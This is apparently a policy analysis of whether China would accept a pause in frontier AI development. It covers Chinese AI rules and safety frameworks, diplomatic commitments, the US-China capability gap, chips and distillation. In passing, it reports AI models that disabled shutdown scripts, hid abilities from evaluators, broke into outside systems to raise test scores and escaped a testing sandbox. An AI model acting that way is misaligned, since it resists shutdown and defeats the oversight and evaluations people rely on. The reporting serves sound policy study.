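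### What the company heads say they are building

Several heads of Chinese AI companies are much more explicit about their goals than the government. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, has talked about research on superintelligence and aiming "to lead the world".

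Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), said in early 2025 that AGI was the company's ultimate goal. He gave a commercial reason, arguing that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. That September he called AGI "a certainty" and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Wu is at least one exception to the impression jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

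Other executives disagree. Robin Li of Baidu said the best AI of the time was "far from AGI", and Huawei's Ren Zhengfei thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems. The ambitious founders don't speak for Beijing, but they would probably lobby against a pause, and officials rely on their companies, among others, to carry out AI Plus.

Chinese companies are also working on AI that helps build AI, usually without calling it recursive self-improvement. According to Qian, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its system had found over 100 new neural-network designs on its own in two days, and described a "self-evolving closed loop" in which records of the AI's work feed back into its training. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code, about the same share as Anthropic reported for May. Both figures come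 from the companies themselves, and writing code is only part of AI research. By November, Zhipu was saying it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

Many Chinese scientists expect the decisive feedback loop in AI to involve robots that act in the physical world, observe the results and learn from them. This loop would be slower than a software-only one, and China's factories would be an advantage. An official who believed this might think that a limit on large training runs would do China little harm in the long term, or might see no need for a limit. Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies are automating their own programming because it saves money, so a pause that targeted recursive self-improvement would affect work that China's planning documents never mention by that name.

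### Whether the state is pooling compute

A crash programme to build AGI would need a great many chips in one place. In early 2025, ChinaTalk found no such "whole nation" effort. China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered among small data centres, many of them underused.

The Five-Year Plan does include a drive to pool compute, through a national network that sends work to data centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina that the network is meant to get more from the chips the country already has, because American export controls make new ones scarce. Pooling is useful for running many separate jobs, but much less so for training a frontier model, which normally needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the plan also explores building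 "ultra-large" clusters, which could be used for such training.

The state's money is spread widely too. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, covering robots, new materials and biological manufacturing as well as chips and algorithms. Xi does use the language of national mobilisation. In the Taiwanese account of the April 2025 session, he applied it to advanced chips and basic software. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he again urged a "whole-of-nation" approach and called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", but also warned provinces against reckless spending.

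None of this rules out a secret project. If Beijing began to race, the most likely public signs would be a few companies or laboratories receiving most of the best chips, an end to the limits on Nvidia imports, and AGI appearing in the annual work report with a budget.

### What this implies about a pause

Whether China would pause AI development depends partly on how much its leaders fear losing control of AI, so it can't be inferred solely from whether China is racing to AGI. People on both sides of the dispute make that inference, reasoning that China should be willing to stop if it isn't racing and will refuse if it is.

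| What the leaders mainly want | If they see little danger of losing control | If they see a serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from AI | They refuse, or agree only in return for something else | They may accept a pause that leaves existing models in use |
| To reach AGI first | They refuse | They race if they expect America to, but may accept a pause that both sides can check and enforce |

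A government that wants only economic growth from AI would lose less from a halt to training more capable models than one set on AGI, because it could still put today's models into every factory in China. But it would lose something, since better models would make for better robots and sell more abroad. If it regarded AI as an ordinary technology, it would see no danger that a halt would avert. The hosts of *Kimi and Xi* think this is roughly how Beijing regards AI, as something like the internet, which should be cheap, widespread and protected by good cybersecurity. A government with that view has no reason of its own to want a pause, though it might agree to one in return for a fairly modest concession, such as chip-making equipment.

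A government that is racing to build AI may be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, in which case it would gain from an agreement that stopped both sides. Anthropic is trying to build very powerful AI and has also asked the industry to slow down, so a company, at least, can do both.

The American government's conduct is partial evidence that a government can publicly reject limits on AI and still accept at least one in principle. Trump spoke against limits at the Shenzhen summit, but on the same trip he and Xi agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose remarks VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails". Neither government put the military agreement in a written statement after the talks, and both would give up far less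 under it than under a pause.

Xi's fear of losing control is harder to judge than his wish for growth. Arcesati notes that his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular came in July. She doubts that it shows concern about AI systems acquiring the wrong goals, because "controllable" in Chinese policy can also mean politically obedient, secure against hackers or made in China. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a small but real change. She writes in DigiChina that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and that they take it more seriously now that Chinese models are close to the frontier.

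Fear of AI could also make China's leaders race harder. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, warned publicly of "cognitive warfare against China" using AI, and of threats to "political security". A leader who mainly worries that foreigners will use AI against the Party has a reason to want stronger Chinese models. Leaders would have a reason to want limits on both countries if they thought no government could control a sufficiently advanced model, even one built in China.

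The second fear appeared in a mid-November article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. According to jacquesthibs, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative outlet. Some readers took the warning as the journal's own view. The article did not call for slowing down.

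## China's rules and international commitments on AI risk

The rules China imposes on AI developers are better evidence of what worries the government than the *Qiushi* warning, because companies must spend time and money following the rules, while the warning cost Beijing nothing to print. *AI Policy in China*, by Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing-based AI safety group Concordia AI, sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Most of the binding rules deal with what AI services show the public, while most of the official language about losing control of AI is in documents without legal force.

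### What the law requires of developers

The main regulation is the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. In practice, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

A technical document from February 2024 explains the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to leaking trade secrets, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The document tells companies to be wary of AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but sets no test for any of these.

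The Interim Measures exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Under these rules, a laboratory can train a model of any size, and use it internally to help build the next one, without the CAC's permission. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait until the end of August to open it to everyone. It kept improving the model in the meantime and announced a stronger version in October.

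Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, followed on 15 July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human if someone threatened suicide. It also called for a security assessment once a service had one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Because this threshold is based on user numbers, a far more capable model with few users would not trigger an assessment.

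None of these rules limits how capable a model may become, but neither do the best-known Western laws on advanced AI. Under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute mostly have to assess, manage and report risks. The lack of a limit in Chinese law is therefore weak evidence that Beijing is more opposed to one than other governments are.

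The CAC's work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, comes closest to the American worries. In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines telling developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems.

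### The AI Safety Governance Framework

On 14 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman answered calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering". The same day, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a warning much like Amodei's. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

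TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance with two research bodies close to the regulator and other institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework isn't law. In a state television interview reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. A company can ignore it without breaking any rule, but may then have trouble with the people who decide on its registrations.

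TC260 has published a new version every year since 2024, and its language on losing control has become more concrete.

- In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* considers that version more of a "declaration" of goals and principles.
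- In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of their governing principles.
- In 2026 they cited incidents. A text box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores.

The last of those incidents closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face. TC260 attributes the incidents to industry reports, and American companies have published many such reports. TC260's drafters took these kinds of reports seriously enough to use them in a national framework, whereas the Fudan researchers had treated Anthropic's disclosures largely as advertising.

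The framework's provisions are much less demanding for developers than its preface might suggest. The framework grades risks by where a system is used, how widely it is used, and how intelligent it is, and matches precautions to the grade. Only the intelligence criterion could become a limit on capability. According to a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, the scale has five levels, and an appendix on agents recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. On catastrophic risks, the governing principles call only for "actively" studying guidelines that everyone could agree on.

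The same principles make promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The document also lists export controls as a safety risk, since "individual countries" could cut off chips and software. A Chinese negotiator could cite that passage in AI safety talks to demand chips.

Officials admit that the testing behind these rules is incomplete. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. The plan is to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Nobody has proposed placing permanent outside evaluators inside Chinese companies, an arrangement Anthropic has accepted for itself.

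### What Chinese companies have promised

The strongest promise is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Zhipu and 15 other companies, most of them from outside China, signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. At least three Chinese companies have therefore accepted a conditional pause in principle.

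The companies were supposed to publish their thresholds by February 2025. That March, METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies, none of them Chinese. Without a published threshold, nobody outside Zhipu could tell when its promise to stop applied.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to have safety teams, test models before release, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments do not set any point at which a company must stop.

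Evidence on whether the companies keep these promises is thin, and most of it is discouraging. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. CAICT, a government research institute, runs a safety benchmark that once included topics such as "appeal for power". But Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, noticed that the benchmark's May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, or making things up (ChinAI). If CAICT still tests for the other topics, outsiders can't see the results.

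There is some restraint over releases. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported on 10 September that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release can give a developer time to notice misuse before everyone has the model, but it doesn't slow the training of the next one. In August a British government institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around its testing sandbox, so the behaviour that worries the CAC has now appeared in a Chinese model as well as in American ones.

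### What Beijing has promised other countries

Almost none of China's international commitments on AI has any means of enforcement, so they differ more in how much China would have to give up to keep them than in how binding they are.

| Commitment | What China promised | Can others check? | Cost to China | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | To cooperate on identifying AI risks | Too vague to check | Almost none | In part |
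| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Not from outside | Little | No known breach or follow-up |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Training, aid and shared standards | Mostly | Money and staff | Agreement signed, programmes due over five years |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks with Washington on risks and benefits | Yes | Officials' time | No formal session announced |
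| Incident channel, September 2026 | A line for communicating about AI incidents | Only if outsiders learn of an incident | Embarrassment, perhaps secrets | No known rules, staff or use |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Not from outside | Depends on the wording | Nothing in writing |

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. They acknowledged that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but accepted no specific duty to prevent it. Zeng Yi, the scientist who later told *People's Daily* that it was better to slow down a bit, joined the advisory panel of the international scientific report that came out of the summit. China did not sign the declaration at the Seoul summit in 2024, but it signed the one at the Paris summit in 2025, which the United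 States and Britain refused to sign.

**Nuclear weapons.** Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. But no inspector could confirm that either country was complying without access to its most secret systems. The statement also required little of either leader, because neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine.

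Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement of the **World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Foreign Ministry (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Outsiders could check most of these promises by counting what China delivers.

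China will spend substantial money on WAICO, but for the purpose of spreading AI. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from the same Fudan centre that criticised Anthropic, presents the organisation as a platform for the Global South. The report also calls for governments to draw "clear red lines on security issues", which WAICO might one day discuss. For now, WAICO's founding pledges contain nothing like a limit on frontier models, and the ministry did not name the United States among the signatories.

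**The dialogue with Washington.** After Trump and Xi met in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI in nearly the same words, though Washington called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Both said that the "next exchange" would take place in or by November, so the governments apparently counted an earlier conversation as the first. That may have been the conversation about AI during the trade talks in New York on 20 September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions in one sentence.

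Neither government appears to have announced a formal session since. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments might count that as the November exchange, but there is no sign that their technical experts met. The precedent isn't encouraging either, since American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and never arranged a second round under Biden.

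Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." In Washington, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks there do not confirm Trump's account, which is second-hand and suited his argument against new limits.

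The **incident channel** would tell each side more about the other than anything else on the list, because using it could mean admitting that one of its own models had escaped control. So far it is little more than an intention. When the two governments announced it, they did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each would have to disclose (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

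In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo explained that before the planned channel could work, both governments would have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. China has already taken part of the first step, because network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities since November 2025. That rule might cover an agent that hacked a hospital, but probably not a model that deceived its testers inside a laboratory. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

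**Military decisions.** The Shenzhen understanding is known mainly from Bessent's television interview of 20 November, in which he described it in several ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

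The understanding, if read broadly, would rule out drones that choose their own targets, a real sacrifice for either army. On the narrowest reading, it would change almost nothing, since generals already order major operations. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published the same commitment. Without a Chinese text of the understanding, nobody can say which version Xi accepted or hold him to it.

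### Concern about AI, or control of it

MIRI and other campaigners think this record shows that Beijing is really concerned about AI risk, and that a pause could build on that concern. MIRI quotes Xi's call in Shanghai for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which would be useful in a pause. A more sceptical reading is that Beijing wants politically obedient AI and influence over other countries' rules, and is deliberately choosing not to limit AI's capabilities.

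Sceptics can point out that binding rules, with penalties, prohibit a company from releasing a chatbot that expresses the wrong views on Taiwan, while at most non-binding advice covers an unreleased model that learns to copy itself. Framework 3.0 was also probably at least partly diplomatic in purpose. TC260 published it, with a full English translation in the official text, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. The day after publication, Guo Jiakun cited it to foreign reporters as proof that China acts on AI risk (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

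But diplomacy doesn't explain the warnings in the 2024 and 2025 versions, which came out before the American proposals, or the effort regulators are putting into agents. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the 2025 version as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Timing may also explain part of the gap between advice and law. Chinese regulators often try out a requirement in a technical document before making it a formal standard, as they did with the 2024 tests for chatbots. Agents that can break into other companies' systems are much newer than chatbots that say forbidden things, so one would expect the law on them to lag.

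Both readings are probably right about different officials, and about the same officials at different times. But concern about AI need not lead to a pause. Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as "a powerful but governable technology", in the words of CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An official who trusts standards and testing to contain the danger will respond to a worse danger with more of both. Around the end of 2025, the think tank that tested the coding models acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. TC260's preface suggests that this judgement has since begun to change among the regulator's advisers.

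China could still use rules made for political control to enforce a pause. The government held back Baidu's chatbot for five months and could hold back a model for other reasons. It already has the staff, the registrations and companies that obey it, but it has no rule that applies before release, while a model is still being trained or used inside the laboratory. The mandatory standard on agents will give some indication of whether Beijing wants such a rule. The sceptical reading will be much harder to defend if the standard requires companies to test for deception or self-copying before they use a model internally. A standard that covers only products on sale would leave Chinese developers as free as they are now to build the systems that TC260 warns about.

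## The gap between Chinese and American AI, and what follows if China refuses

Chinese law lets companies train the most capable models they can, but throughout 2026 their best models were several months behind the best American ones. The lag affects what Beijing would gain or lose from a mutual pause, and it limits how long the United States could slow down alone before China caught up.

### How far behind Chinese models are

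A lag of six months means today's best Chinese model performs about as well as the best American model did six months ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the lag between open-weight and closed models. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese.

Epoch combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

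Epoch warns that these figures may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the same pattern when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model was about two months behind American models on benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which includes unpublished tests. It was nearly level in mathematics but scored 44% on an unpublished programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI serves a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

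The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison of how well models attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier in longer simulated attacks on company networks. AISI cautions that these results don't measure other abilities.

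In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at building the visible part of websites on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the excitement. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Across 41 software flaws, K3 never managed the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models managed it on 20.

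K3 was still good enough for a lot of paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. Both models are also cheap. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) describes a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which building a website for a mock coffee shop cost $11.91 with K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. A country can therefore lag in the most advanced models and still take customers from the leader.

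Chinese state media prefer a measure that makes the gap look tiny. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a similar figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, based on Arena scores of 1,503 and 1,464. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the percentage difference between them means very little. A 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The Arena gap was smaller in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed by 5 points.

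By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one widely used index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The index had recently changed its methods in a way that hurt Chinese models slightly, so some of the difference may come from that change.

| Who measured | Period in 2026 | What they compared | Lag in months |
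|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 |
| AISI | Published in July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyberattacks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyberattacks | 6–7 |
| Tom's Hardware | November | A projection, if current restrictions bite | Up to 9 |

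The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These lags are all for models available for testing. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for a while, but Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly.

### Chips and money

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in production at about 50 to 1 and forecasts that American chips will provide two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. These figures are roughly consistent. If China makes 1 unit of compute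 for every 50 the United States makes, and buys or rents 2 of those 50, it has 3 units to the American 48, or one sixteenth as much.

Estimates of China's own chip output vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned about 600,000 of its leading chip for 2026. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Chinese engineers said these chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Fast memory is also scarce, and according to 80,000 Hours only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips used Chinese-made memory.

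China gets American chips in several ways:

- **Licensed sales.** Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, but Beijing held its companies back, as we have seen. They instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, intended for games and design work, that fall just below the legal limit.
- **Smuggling.** American prosecutors accused one network of moving, or trying to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. The total is uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, most likely about 140,000.
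- **Renting.** This is the largest channel, and it was legal when 80,000 Hours described it. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

In the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

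The gap in spending is smaller than the gap in compute. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that the biggest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, and the biggest Chinese ones about $102 billion. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese government funds make that comparison unreliable.

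### Do Chinese developers copy American models?

IFP estimates that China would be about 13 months behind the United States if compute were the only factor, and that distillation recovers about half of that, or 6.5 months. To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it millions of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude in this way, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it said Alibaba had collected more than 151 million in three months. China rejects such charges. In April Guo Jiakun called American accusations over AI companies' intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). China's embassy in Washington later said the same of claims that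 Moonshot had distilled American models and trained on restricted chips.

Only Anthropic can see its logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But its figures are specific, and the denials don't address them. Distillation is also a standard technique, which DeepSeek has openly used to make small versions of its own models. It would be surprising if no Chinese company had tried it on Claude. How much Chinese companies gained from it is far less certain, because a count of exchanges doesn't show what a model learned from them. IFP had to rely on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's published experiments.

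Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. If distillation is worth as much as IFP thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year. The gap appears to have widened in November, which fits that prediction, but the rules on renting chips tightened at about the same time, so we can't tell which caused it.

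Chinese developers also benefit from following American companies. They can buy older training data cheaply, read about methods that American companies have already shown to work, and avoid paying for failed experiments. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

### What a follower wants

A country that is behind in AI has good reasons to refuse a pause. A freeze would keep it in second place just as its companies were winning customers abroad, and it might expect to catch up if development continued. Kimi K3 could have given Chinese officials that expectation in July 2026. In the game-theoretic model of a moratorium described earlier, a laggard likewise raced when a confident leader would have stopped.

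The same follower might welcome a pause if it expected the leader to pull away. American companies have 16 times the compute, and AI that helps with research would probably benefit them most. Washington can also cut off access to rented chips, and American companies can block distillation, so Beijing does not fully control how fast its own laboratories advance. By late November it had become more plausible that the United States would pull away. Beijing might therefore respond differently to an offer of a mutual pause in the winter than it would have in July, even if nobody there had changed their mind about the dangers of AI.

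A long pause would help China narrow the gap in compute if it stopped the training of new models but not the building of chip factories. According to projections reported to the US Congress, China will make a chip as good as the H200 in 2028. Beijing should therefore prefer a long pause without limits on chips, and Washington a short pause or one that also limits chips.

Both arguments assume that Beijing cares a lot about a few months' lead. Kristy Loke, a researcher writing with Graylin and colleagues, doubts that it does. She thinks that by emphasising open AI, Xi implicitly rejects the idea that a short lead at the frontier is decisive. A government with that view would have less reason to fear that a pause would keep it in second place, but also less reason to give something up to stop the leader.

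### What export controls do to a refusal

Export controls make a Chinese refusal less of a problem for the United States, because the further China falls behind, the longer American companies can slow down without losing the lead. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each halving of Chinese compute should eventually set China back by about another three months, before accounting for distillation. The controls seem to work where governments enforce them. After Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

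But the controls also give Beijing a reason to refuse. Alvin Graylin, who attended the July conference in Shanghai, heard that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as China's main grievance against Washington. The people he met were willing to cooperate on AI safety but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Some argued that laboratories short of chips spend less on safety testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a company with too little compute could plausibly save it for training.

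Controls also encourage China to develop substitutes. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and Graylin notes that successful workarounds become permanent, while Washington can revise its controls at any time. Tightening the controls therefore helps less than it once did, though he thinks they still hinder China.

Washington could instead offer to relax some controls in return for a pause. But China could leave the pause a year later and keep any chips it had bought. Rented chips would be a safer concession, because an American or Malaysian data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the agreement. Taking companies off a blacklist is also reversible, and was the request Graylin heard most often.

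### The argument from refusal to racing

The usual argument that China's refusal obliges the United States to keep racing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China will not pause.
2. If the United States pauses alone, China will overtake it.
3. Being overtaken is worse than the danger of racing.
4. Therefore the United States must not pause.

The evidence so far doesn't establish the first premise. If it is true, the second depends on how long and how completely the United States pauses, and on how much of China's progress comes from following American work.

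### Would China overtake a country that slowed down?

Suppose the American lead is seven months, close to the average lag Epoch has found for Chinese models. The table below measures the lead in months of normal progress. The first column of results assumes China keeps advancing at its present speed whatever American companies do. The second assumes half of China's speed comes from following American companies, so China drops to half speed if they stop and to three-quarters speed if they slow to half speed.

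| What American companies do | Lead left if China is independent | Lead left if half of China's speed depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Stop for 12 months | China is 5 months ahead | 1 month |
| Work at half speed for 6 months | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| Work at half speed for 12 months | 1 month | 4 months |

China overtakes the United States in only one of the eight cases, where American companies halt for a year and China does not slow down at all. If American companies stopped indefinitely, China would catch up after seven months in the first column and after 14 in the second. The second figure matches ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States, which gives some support to the assumption of one half.

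The results depend on the starting lead. If the lead is Epoch's four months instead of seven, a six-month halt would put an independent China two months ahead and leave a dependent one a month behind. If the lead is nine months, even an independent China would be three months behind after six months.

The table leaves out several things. Chinese companies could keep learning from American models that were already public, so they might not slow down at once. If AI began to speed up research dramatically, a month of lead would be worth far more than it is today, and if a Chinese company reached that point during an American halt, American companies might never catch up. But American companies would still have most of the world's AI chips and could probably restart faster than they stopped.

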